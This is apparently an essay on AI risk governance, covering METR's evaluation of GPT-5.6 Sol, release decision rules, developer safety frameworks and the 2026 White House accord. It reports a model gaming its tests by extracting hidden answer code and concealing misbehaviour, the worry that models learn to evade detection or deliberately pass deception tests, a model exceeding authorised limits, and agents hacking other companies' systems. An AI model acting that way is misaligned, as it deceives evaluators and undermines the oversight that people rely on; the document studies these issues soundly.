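Judgement can change a measurement even after everyone has agreed on the test. This happened in June, when METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

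GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also published the results under two other rules.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
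| Leave it out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

If a deployment threshold were 40 hours, a full working week, the model would pass under METR's usual rule and fail under the other two.

The arithmetic behind all of these figures is correct, and which is most useful depends partly on what someone wants to know. An employer who needs a working program would count cheating as failure, because a model that only tricks the tests is of no use to them. A security officer who worries that a model might get around obstacles could regard the same behaviour as the ability she is looking for. METR's usual rule also has the advantage of keeping models comparable with each other.

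But much of the problem is technical, and public debate would not solve it. The estimate of 270 hours is far longer than any task in the test, and excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Better tasks that the model could not cheat on would help more than agreement about values.

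The choice of a 50 per cent success rate is also open to question. A program that fails half the time is useless for many jobs, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may be dangerous with a program that succeeds much less often.

### From ability to danger

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the critical level of self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max earlier, it had a usable time horizon estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes and could argue that the model was a low-risk improvement in line with the trend. It had to judge the danger of GPT-5.6 Sol without a reliable measure of the model's ability. Its conclusion may well have been the best available judgement, but outsiders can't fully check it. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had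 a legal right to block conclusions based on unpublished information, although METR says the company's review did not change its conclusions.

Even when the measurement is good, a fall in observed misbehaviour is hard to interpret, because a model might be safer or might be better at hiding. METR found that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught this. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

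Raman and colleagues face the same difficulty with a threshold they suggest for deception. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it could tell a test from real use at least 60 per cent of the time, unless there was strong evidence that it was aligned. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. But they admit that a deceptive model could pass by deliberately answering at random.

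Danger also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to cause harm, whether they can get materials, and how good the defences are. These are factual questions, but for rare catastrophes the answers are extremely uncertain. Raman and colleagues mention an estimate that laboratory accidents could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, and other researchers disputed the assumptions behind even that wide range. This uncertainty is one reason developers mostly use capability thresholds, which require no estimate of how often an attack will happen.

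As Raman and colleagues point out, a capability threshold still contains an implicit answer to the question of how much risk is acceptable. One of their proposals is to treat a model as intolerable if it raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points. A model that raised it from 60 to 85 per cent would reach this threshold, but one that raised it from 1 to 20 per cent would not, even though it would make each attempt 20 times as likely to succeed. They chose 25 to leave a margin of safety before more severe levels, and it roughly matches a threshold that the developer Anthropic had used. They did not derive it from an estimate of harm.

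Setting a threshold also means choosing which estimate to compare with it when results are uncertain. If a study finds a rise of 20 points, with a plausible range from 12 to 28, the model passes a 25-point threshold on the average but fails it on the upper end. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger study in such cases. That is good advice when there is time, but someone has to decide what happens to the model until the study is finished.

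### How much danger is too much

Suppose everyone accepts an estimate that a model has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous. Whether to release it still depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Let *W* be the cost of wrongly withholding a safe model, such as medical discoveries that come later than they could have, and let *H* be the cost of wrongly releasing a dangerous one. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, releasing it has an expected cost of *pH*, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*. Withholding is better when

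*pH* > (1 − *p*)*W*

which is the same as

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *H*)

The numbers below apply this rule to the agreed estimate of 2 per cent.

| Cost of a wrongful release | Highest acceptable probability | Expected cost of releasing | Expected cost of withholding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 times *W* | 5% | 0.38*W* | 0.98*W* | Release |
| 99 times *W* | 1% | 1.98*W* | 0.98*W* | Withhold |

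Two people can therefore agree about the evidence and the rule and still reach opposite decisions. Part of their disagreement may be factual, since *H* depends on how many people a dangerous model would hurt. Even if they agree on that number, they may disagree about how much worse those injuries are than a delay in finding new medicines.

The rule also works backwards, from a threshold to the value judgement it implies. A committee that sets a limit of 10 per cent is treating a wrongful release as nine times as bad as a wrongful delay, even if none of its members has said so. A limit of 0.1 per cent implies a ratio of 999 to 1. Committee members shocked by the ratio have a reason to change the limit.

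Besides releasing or withholding, the developer can usually wait for another test. A perfect test would remove the expected loss from a mistaken decision. In the first row of the table, where releasing is the better choice, that loss is 0.38*W*, so the test is worth waiting for only if the loss from delay is smaller. In the second row, the limit is 0.98*W*. Real tests are imperfect and would be worth less.

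Delay can harm some groups much more than others. The US Food and Drug Administration had become cautious about trials of new drugs because many promising ones had turned out to have unacceptable side effects. During the AIDS epidemic, activists and doctors got the agency to accept faster procedures in some situations, as the National Research Council describes. For patients who were likely to die soon, waiting for more safety data was much more harmful than the usual procedures had accounted for.

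### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up all the harm on each side, so it does not show who gains and who suffers. A model's benefits might go mainly to its developer and paying customers, while a pandemic could kill people who had never heard of the model. Raman and colleagues note that infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poorer one.

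The rule also leaves out consent. Early in the cold war, US agencies exposed people to radiation in experiments, in some cases without their informed consent, citing national security. Many people were outraged when the experiments became public. A calculation showing that the research had saved more people than it hurt would probably not have satisfied them, because they objected partly to the agencies using people without asking. A surgeon can ask her patient for consent, but nobody can get individual consent from everyone a model might endanger.

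Another question is whether separate people's losses can be added together at all. The National Research Council argues that no analysis can determine whether a 30 per cent lifetime risk of cancer for one person is better or worse than a 15 per cent risk for each of two people. The decision rule treats the two cases as equal because the expected number of cancers is the same. Someone who cares about fairness might prefer to spread the risk, while someone else might prefer to expose as few people as possible.

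A defender of the rule could give extra weight to harms that fall on poor people or on people who did not consent. This is a reasonable improvement, but somebody has to choose the weights. Adding weights will also fail to persuade anyone who thinks that exposing people to a serious risk of death for others' benefit violates their rights, however small the expected harm. But a complete ban on imposing risks on others would rule out driving, so almost everyone accepts some trade-off between risks to some people and benefits to others.

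Raman and colleagues take a stricter view of the worst cases. They write that "intolerable risks are absolute" and that no benefit could justify accepting them. If this meant that *H* was infinite, the highest acceptable probability would be zero, and a developer could never release anything, because nobody can prove that a model has no chance of causing a catastrophe. They clearly don't intend this, because they also say that a small, detectable increase in risk need not be intolerable. They seem to think that trade-offs are acceptable only below a certain level of risk. But then someone has to weigh benefits against dangers to choose that level.

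Applying the rule to one model at a time can also be misleading. If developers released 50 models that each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, the probability that at least one was dangerous would be about 39 per cent. A public that would accept a 1 per cent risk might not accept a 39 per cent risk.

### When a model crosses the line

Crossing a threshold need not stop a release. Raman and colleagues say that crossing some thresholds should lead only to stronger safeguards, and that regulators could keep a model out of particular uses, such as healthcare, where its risks are too uncertain. Technical experts can estimate how well a safeguard works, but whether the remaining danger is acceptable is still a value judgement.

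The consequences of crossing a threshold also affect how hard people look for danger. If any detectable increase in ability stopped a release, a developer would have a reason to run insensitive tests. Raman and colleagues therefore want thresholds high enough that companies are not punished for careful measurement. This is an advantage of a higher threshold, but it also means accepting some known increases in risk.

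The timing of a test also matters. In East Liverpool, Ohio, the authorities postponed the definitive risk analysis of a hazardous waste incinerator until after test burns. Some neighbours feared that by then the owners would have invested so much that the government could not refuse permission, whatever the results. Testing a model after its developer has trained it and announced a launch date could raise the same suspicion.

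### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and safety organisations have been deciding for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Their paper mainly concerns military systems and critical infrastructure. They distinguish a risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society or individual will bear, from a risk threshold, the measured level at which someone has to act. In their view, a threshold should come from a tolerance that people have agreed on democratically, and engineers should then show that a system stays below the threshold.

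They take this division from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risks, and that giving experts the decision was a sign of autocracy. One of his examples shows why the decision is not technical. Some people think it is worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each. An engineer can calculate that the number of days is the same, but she can't use engineering to decide whether the two are equally bad.

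Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have skipped this step, citing published safety frameworks in which companies promise to prevent "large-scale catastrophe" without defining it or stating what probability of it would be acceptable. By contrast, the strictest standard level for industrial safety systems allows at most one failure in every 10,000 times a system is needed. Their criticism of vague promises is convincing, but a precise failure rate is much easier to state for a valve that either closes or does not than for a model that people use in thousands of ways. They would reply that this is a reason to assess each use separately, as aviation authorities certify an aircraft design for particular conditions.

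Starr's own work went beyond technical measurement. He recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in everyday life. This doesn't contradict his view, because recommending a limit is not the same as deciding it. But his reasoning is doubtful, since people may live with a danger only because they can't afford to avoid it.

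Khlaaf and Myers West also say that Americans largely set safety limits, including those for nuclear power, through broad democratic deliberation. The National Research Council describes a less encouraging case. The US government spent billions of dollars studying where to store nuclear waste permanently, and by 1996 many technical specialists considered Yucca Mountain in Nevada potentially acceptable, but most Nevadans did not. Some thought it unfair to send the waste to a state that had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the country's nuclear testing site, a complaint that the studies of leakage did not address.

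Raman and colleagues agree that companies should not set risk tolerances alone. They cite a survey of AI experts in which between 51 and 78 per cent agreed that third parties should set the thresholds, and almost 97 per cent thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment when a model crosses one. But the third parties could be other experts, and the survey does not show that the public agrees with any of these experts. Raman and colleagues want researchers and civil society to assess how severe the harms are, regulators to say how much harm is acceptable, and developers to show that their models stay within the limit.

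The two papers differ most on what to do before tolerances are agreed. Khlaaf and Myers West expect that agreement could take years or decades, while Raman and colleagues want "good, not perfect" thresholds now. Since companies will keep releasing models either way, a provisional threshold seems better than none, as long as the people who set it admit that nobody has yet agreed to the tolerance behind it.

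### Whether experts can supply only the facts

A strong argument supports Starr's division, in which experts measure and the public or its representatives decide. If an evaluator lets her own view of acceptable risk affect her results, readers cannot tell which parts they should believe and which they may reject. The division also protects findings from pressure, because an official who wants a model released has no right to change the test score.

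Many philosophers of science doubt that experts can separate the two so cleanly. *The Democratic Control of the Scientific Control of Politics* (Brown 2013) reviews several of their arguments, including one from Heather Douglas about error. A scientist who tests a hypothesis has to decide how many false alarms and how many missed dangers to accept. Lowering one usually raises the other, unless she collects more data. In the small trial described earlier, an evaluator could raise a false alarm by reporting that the model helps novices, or miss a danger by reporting no effect. Which mistake to risk depends on how bad each would be.

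The evaluator could avoid this choice by reporting only the numbers, 4 of 20 and 8 of 20, and letting officials interpret them. This would help, and evaluators should probably do it more often. But she would still have chosen the task, decided what counted as success, and perhaps excluded some participants. METR, for example, had to decide how to handle cheating before it could produce a time horizon.

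Brown still wants experts to direct policy, because he thinks that most citizens and many politicians cannot evaluate complicated policies, and that political disputes often depend on facts. During the US debate over healthcare reform in 2009 and 2010, for example, people argued largely about how much the reforms would cost and how many people would gain access to care. But he also wants the public to have a say in the value judgements that experts make as they direct policy. He calls this combination "democratic technocracy".

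Brown's healthcare example may not show as much as he hopes. People sometimes argue about costs because it is more respectable than saying they do not want to pay for someone else's treatment, and they might still oppose a reform after learning it was cheap. But his proposal for experts is close to Dewey's account of officers. Someone who makes value judgements that affect the public should be authorised by the public and answer to it, and Brown suggests experts could be more accountable if they had to state openly what role values played in their work.

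This gives defenders of Starr's division a good reply. Even if experts can't remove value judgements from their findings, they can often show where those judgements are. METR did this by publishing three estimates with the rule behind each. An evaluator could also state which harms she left out, what she compared the model with, and how likely her test was to miss a real effect.

The reply has a limit, because people can disclose only the judgements and assumptions they have noticed. The British scientists who misadvised Cumbrian sheep farmers after Chernobyl had assumed that the soil would trap radioactive caesium, which was true of the clay soils of southern England but not of Cumbria's acidic, peaty ones. More openness would not have helped much if the scientists did not realise they were making a questionable assumption. They needed people who knew the land to question them.

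### Analysis and deliberation by turns

The National Research Council's method is meant to raise such questions early enough to matter. An influential 1983 report, known as the Red Book, had treated the description of a risk as the last step of a scientific assessment, a summary that needed very little further judgement. *Understanding Risk* treats this as a serious mistake. By the time officials receive the summary, scientists have already chosen which harms to consider, which comparison to make and which assumptions to use.

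The committee recommended alternating between analysis and deliberation. In analysis, experts answer factual questions using rigorous methods that others can repeat. In deliberation, officials, experts and the people affected discuss what they need to know, consider what the results mean, and raise new questions. The first deliberation guides the first analysis, the results change the next deliberation, and the process continues until the participants understand the choice well enough to make it. The committee wanted scientists to get the science right and to get "the right science", meaning answers to the questions on which the decision depends. It did not want anyone to settle facts by bargaining.

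In 1992 and 1993, for example, interested parties negotiated a limit on chlorine by-products in drinking water at the invitation of the Environmental Protection Agency, with help from a technical committee. Chlorine kills dangerous microbes but leaves by-products that may be harmful, so a strict limit on the by-products could increase the danger from the microbes. The negotiators soon found that they knew too little about the quality of untreated water in different regions. They therefore proposed a provisional limit and a rule requiring large water suppliers to collect the missing information, and planned to reconsider the limit a few years later.

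A regulator could treat a frontier model similarly. Before testing began, a group that included doctors, security specialists and members of the public could discuss which harms and comparisons mattered to them. If the tests then showed that the model helped novices with only one stage of a dangerous task, the group could ask evaluators to find out how difficult the other stages were. The regulator might set a provisional threshold and require the developer to report how people used the model. The comparison with water is imperfect because a water supplier can change its treatment next year, but a developer cannot take back a model's full code and parameters after publishing them.

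The results of alternating between analysis and deliberation depend heavily on whom the organisers invite, so the method does not by itself give the public a say. When the Florida Power Corporation looked for a site for a new power station, its consultants and advisers went through five rounds of analysis and discussion, but the company's staff and an outside advisory group did most of the discussing.

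The evidence that it works is also fairly weak. The National Research Council admitted that many of its examples had not been carefully evaluated and that success had no clear definition. Its *Six Cases in Risk Analysis and Characterization*, an appendix that includes the water and power station cases, warns readers not to assume that any of the six succeeded. Cost is another concern, and the committee recommended saving the most elaborate procedures for new or controversial decisions. Brown adds that some subjects may be too technical, or too far from most people's experience, for the public to take part usefully.

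AI evaluators often can't tell the public exactly how a model helped with a weapon. But a group doesn't need those details to discuss whether to count cheating as failure, which error is worse, or whether a new model should get credit for being no more dangerous than the last one. It could settle these questions before anyone knows whether a particular model will pass. The committee saw all of this as leading up to a decision, and if the participants still disagree at the end, somebody needs the authority to choose.

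## Developers that set their own thresholds

For most frontier models, employees of the company that built the model decide how much danger is too much. They write their decisions into a safety framework, a policy in which the developer explains which dangers it tests for, what level of ability would call for more safeguards, and what it will do if it can't provide them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then. All twelve had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework, and six other companies had made the same promise but had not kept it.

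Some governments now rely on these documents. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they break it, though each developer still largely decides what its own framework requires. Developers who sign the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act must supply a framework that meets certain criteria.

### Who writes, judges and relaxes the rules

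A framework consists mainly of promises that if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, the company will add certain safeguards, and if those aren't good enough, it will hold the model back. Someone has to set these levels and judge whether a model has reached one. Someone may also be able to change the levels or relax the requirements attached to them. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave all of these powers to people inside the company or on its governing bodies.

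Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, staff reported on a new model's abilities and safeguards to the chief executive and to a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving decisions to train or release models. These two shared their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The board approved changes to the policy, and the company consulted the trust about them. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group judged what level a model had reached and made recommendations to the company's leaders, who could also decide without it. A board committee could review the leaders' decisions, and the full board could reverse them. Google DeepMind said "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review changes to its framework, but did not make clear whether they would only give advice.

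Anthropic and OpenAI also allowed themselves to judge their safeguards by what competitors were doing. Anthropic reasoned that if another company had built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, its own model would add little to the risk, so it might lower its requirements. This may be correct for any one company, but Raman and colleagues warned against relying on such comparisons. Google DeepMind set levels for misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, but called them exploratory and declined to say what risk it would accept at those levels.

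### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has two main levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. In the version of its safety framework that Stelling and colleagues graded, it promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level. It described in detail how it would secure a High model against theft, but not how it would secure a Critical one.

OpenAI first applied the Critical level to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached this level for cyberattacks. Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it classed Astra as Critical and said only a small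 group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber abilities. Two days later it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

Because of the classification, OpenAI delayed some work and withheld abilities that customers would have paid for. A company that cared only about sales would probably have chosen a less alarming word, although calling a model dangerously capable could also advertise it.

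Still, OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, decided that Astra met it, designed the safeguards and judged them sufficient for release. Anyone relying on the earlier framework could not have predicted how soon a Critical model would reach the public, because OpenAI had not said in advance what would make one safe enough. Outsiders also knew little about what would come next. In an interview with Axios (2026) on 2 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked people to "take our word for it" that much more capable models were on the way. It may be reasonable to take his word about a model's abilities, but deferring to him on whether the remaining danger is acceptable is a separate matter.

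### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. If the safeguards fell short, it would pause training more capable models. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with one based on safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

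A serious argument supports the change. If a careful company stops while less careful ones continue, the less careful ones will still build dangerous models. The careful company also loses money it could have spent on safety research. Keeping a promise to pause alone might therefore make everyone slightly less safe, and a company that came to believe this would have a good reason to break the promise.

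But the new condition removes the pledge in most of the situations where it would have mattered. At most one company can have a significant lead over all the others, so if every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, the rest could continue, and in a close race nobody would have to stop. This is the coordination problem described earlier, which no company can solve by rewriting its own policy.

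The way the pledge ended also matters, because normally only the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. Anthropic made its promise to the public, but its board could change the policy without asking anyone outside the company. Employees or governments that had relied on the pledge could complain but had no vote. Perhaps such a pledge is better seen as a published intention, which people may sensibly revise when circumstances change. If so, officials should not treat it as a substitute for a rule.

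Other companies have weakened their frameworks more quietly. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI removed the specific capability thresholds in its draft framework from the final version in August 2025. The company's model Grok 4 had done well enough on cyber tests to exceed the draft thresholds.

### Twelve frameworks graded

The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk. They took standards from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and turned them into 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs its own decisions. A company scored zero on a criterion its framework did not mention and up to 100 per cent on one it addressed fully. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

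| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

The last row shows what a company could score by copying the best existing practice on each point. It suggests that companies could improve a good deal, especially in governance, without inventing new practices.

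Stelling and colleagues found that no company documented a process for deciding how much risk it would accept. Almost all companies scored zero on seeking outside guidance, such as from the public or a regulator. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent for mentioning outside research and information from industry forums.

The companies that put numbers on serious harm chose very different ones. For deliberate misuse, xAI's threshold was more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither said what probability of such harm it would accept, and without that the thresholds determine very little about how much risk is acceptable. A 1 in 10 chance of 5,000 deaths means 500 expected deaths, while a 1 in 10,000 chance means 0.5.

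Low scores do not prove that a company is reckless. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a company that had privately consulted a regulator would get no credit for it, and one that wrote good promises and ignored them would score well. The benchmark was deliberately demanding for a young industry. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third of the twelve. The rankings also depend on the method: Meta did slightly better than Google DeepMind here, but another assessment, which covered more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. The finding about public input is more reliable than the rankings because it depends on whether a company wrote anything on the subject and very little on fine judgements about quality.

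### The case for letting developers decide

A developer can watch a model throughout its training, test it without its safeguards, and see how people misuse it after release. Outside evaluators usually see a model later and for less time, and they often depend on the developer for information, as METR did when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer can also act faster than a legislature. OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August while it was still unsure how dangerous the model was, and a government would probably have needed longer just to find out there was a problem.

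Developers also control who can use a model, and they can retrain it or switch it off. Even a regulator that ordered a shutdown would usually need the company to carry it out. So developers will make many of the decisions that affect safety under any arrangement. But just as controlling the brakes doesn't entitle a train driver to set the speed limit, a developer's control of a model doesn't settle who should decide what counts as dangerous.

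The best evidence for trusting developers is that they are sometimes more cautious than the law requires. In September 2026, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* described OpenAI's decision to drop the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision was presumably expensive. CTech cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of the year, on revenue of $6.7 billion. OpenAI also had its reputation to protect, because its agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, but a good decision still keeps people safe when the motives are mixed.

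A defender of developers could add that the government might be less careful than the developers are. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, an opinion article very critical of the companies, writes that President Trump threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory power against them if they tried to slow AI development. A government with that attitude might have wanted GPT-6.1 Astra released on schedule. This is a strong reason not to let officials compel a release, but a much weaker reason to let a company release whatever it likes, since a law could set a minimum safety standard and leave developers free to be stricter.

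### Commercial interest and the missing mandate

OpenAI's losses also support the opposite case. A company losing $12.3 billion in a quarter has a strong motive to release its best models soon, which may make its leaders find arguments for release more convincing. Dewey wanted special measures to control such conflicts of interest, but Stelling and colleagues found few such measures. Eight of the twelve companies mentioned no executive responsible for risk, and seven, including OpenAI, did not mention internal audits of their risk management. None promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

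Even a company with excellent controls would have no mandate to decide what risk other people should bear. Altman raised this issue in October 2026, perhaps without meaning to, when he told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers and for people's agency. Stanciuc (2026) reports the remark in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* and notes that her outlet had not seen the full interview, but Austin quotes the same words. Altman said he would not give up the gains from AI for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, but he drew a limit at the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI. He also rejected the idea that a single company should keep the technology and share out its benefits.

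This opinion about risk is quite defensible. Societies accept car crashes and telephone fraud because they value cars and telephones, and banning every model that someone might misuse would deprive many people of something useful. But Altman runs a company that can act on his opinion. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack suffers one of the "bad things" whether or not anyone there agreed to the trade-off.

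Austin objects that "nobody elected Altman to make that choice". She also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. The result makes it hard to argue that the public has quietly agreed to leave the standards to companies, though a poll can't give anyone a mandate, and people may answer differently when they would lose something from a delay.

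OpenAI's leaders have said much the same. In June, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should be developed through democratic institutions with the help of technical expertise. In August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), Altman warned against leaving control of AI to a handful of companies and wanted society's choices to steer it. If society should choose, Altman's view of how much harm is acceptable should count as one contribution, but his company decides by default until someone else does.

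### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as a single page with no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

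The signatories committed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and prevent it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

This would be an improvement for companies that had no internal audit. But the text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, settles little about acceptable risk. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what it intends. A company willing to accept a 5 per cent chance of disaster could pass its audit if its controls reliably kept the chance at 5 per cent. The signatories also declared that every company is responsible for developing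 its own technology safely. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they agreed on no common auditor or testing method, though they plan to meet regularly to develop standards.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies that signed the accord agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to set minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. These deadlines are specific enough for outsiders to notice if a company misses one. But the White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline and no limit on the risk a company may take.

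Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already been working on another voluntary plan, a shared standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. OpenAI confirmed the work in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is modelled on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves, but Austin objects that a federal agency supervises the brokers' organisation and that nobody would supervise this one.

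In November, ten AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic joined six governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security. They committed to some independent testing and to shutting systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

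All of these agreements make it easier to check whether companies do what they say, which is particularly useful after Anthropic's change of policy. But companies can leave an agreement as freely as they joined it. The accord's own signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

### Developers and Dewey's four tests

Dewey's account of public office suggests asking whether a power has a public purpose, whether its holder answers to the people affected, whether those people can make their needs count, and whether the public can take the power back.

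Developers fail the test of function because their power to release a model comes from having built it, not from a public that gave it to them for a purpose. OpenAI could object that it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors, unlike those of an ordinary company, must consider a stated public benefit as well as profit. But the company's founders and owners chose that benefit, and the people who might suffer from a release had no part in choosing it or in selecting the directors.

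Developers do somewhat better on answerability. They answer to their boards and investors, and California can fine them for breaking their frameworks. Customers can also put pressure on them by leaving, but someone who has never used a model cannot, even if an attacker uses it against her. She would have to rely on a court or an official to take up her complaint.

Judging by their frameworks, these developers fail the test of voice, since almost none described seeking outside views on what risk to accept. User complaints and market research would not substitute for those views, because they mostly show what paying customers want.

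The test of withdrawal is harder to apply to developers, because nobody granted them their power. A legislature could restrict releases by passing a new law, as it could for most private businesses, so developers pass in a weak sense. Acting quickly against a single dangerous model would be harder. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that in November, advisers to California's governor recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This would give the public a much more practical way to take control.

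Developers therefore hold no public office, and their frameworks are private policies. These policies may be wise, and a government may decide to enforce them. But when a developer writes that a certain level of risk is acceptable, it is stating only what the developer itself accepts.

### Owners and their own products

An obvious reply is that developers don't need a public office. A company that builds a car or a video game decides when to sell it, and nobody asks whether it has a public mandate. Releasing a model doesn't order anyone to use it either, so it may seem odd to ask whether OpenAI had the authority to release Astra. Dewey himself expected states to leave inventing to private people, and requiring public permission for every new product would prevent many good ones.

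Much of this is correct. Owners may decide what to build, what to charge, and which customers to serve. They also have a strong claim to withhold a product, since outsiders seldom have a right to buy it. OpenAI therefore needed no mandate to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, even if some people would have benefited from it.

Release is different when it endangers people who are neither owners nor customers. Someone who builds a reservoir on her own land may decide how deep to make it and who may fish there, but she may not decide alone how much flood risk the village below should bear. She gives the villagers no orders, but they can't refuse the risk, and her ownership of the water is no reason for them to accept it. Like the strangers who paid more because of Dewey's merchants, the villagers have a claim to have the consequences controlled.

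Liability works well for many products, because the threat of paying makes owners careful and victims get compensation. A defender of ownership could therefore propose that the landowner pay for any damage. But money can't compensate people who have died, and liability works badly when the damage could exceed anything the owner can pay. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, while its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion.

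A better objection is that makers of kitchen knives need no mandate to sell them, even though they know some buyers will hurt people. But knives are familiar, each one can do only limited harm, and legislatures have had centuries to restrict them. A new model might help many attackers at once before any legislature has considered it, and its developer often has to guess what limits legislators would set.

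A model can also affect outsiders before its release. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, as Hindustan Times notes, and some of this happened during testing. A developer can't claim that a test is purely its own business once the model has broken into someone else's computers.

So ownership entitles developers to decide within a limit on the risk to others, and to be more cautious than the limit requires, but not to set the limit. Where no law sets one, a developer may be legally free to release a dangerous model, but only in the sense that nobody has forbidden it. California's advisers similarly recommended that the state, not the companies, set the baseline standards that every developer must meet.

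## Evaluators, auditors and regulators: how a finding becomes binding

If a state sets a baseline standard for AI models, evaluators still have to find out whether a model meets it. Most of them can only report what they find. An evaluator who discovers that a model can help people make a weapon cannot stop its developer from releasing it unless a law or a promise attaches some consequence to her report.

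### What evaluators can and cannot do

An evaluator depends on the developer for access. As an ordinary customer, she could only give the model tasks and see how it responds. She needs a version without safeguards to learn what the model could do for someone who had removed them. She may also need the model's written reasoning and the developer's own test results to judge whether the model is concealing anything. The developer normally decides how much of this she sees and for how long. She then writes a report, and the developer decides what to do about it.

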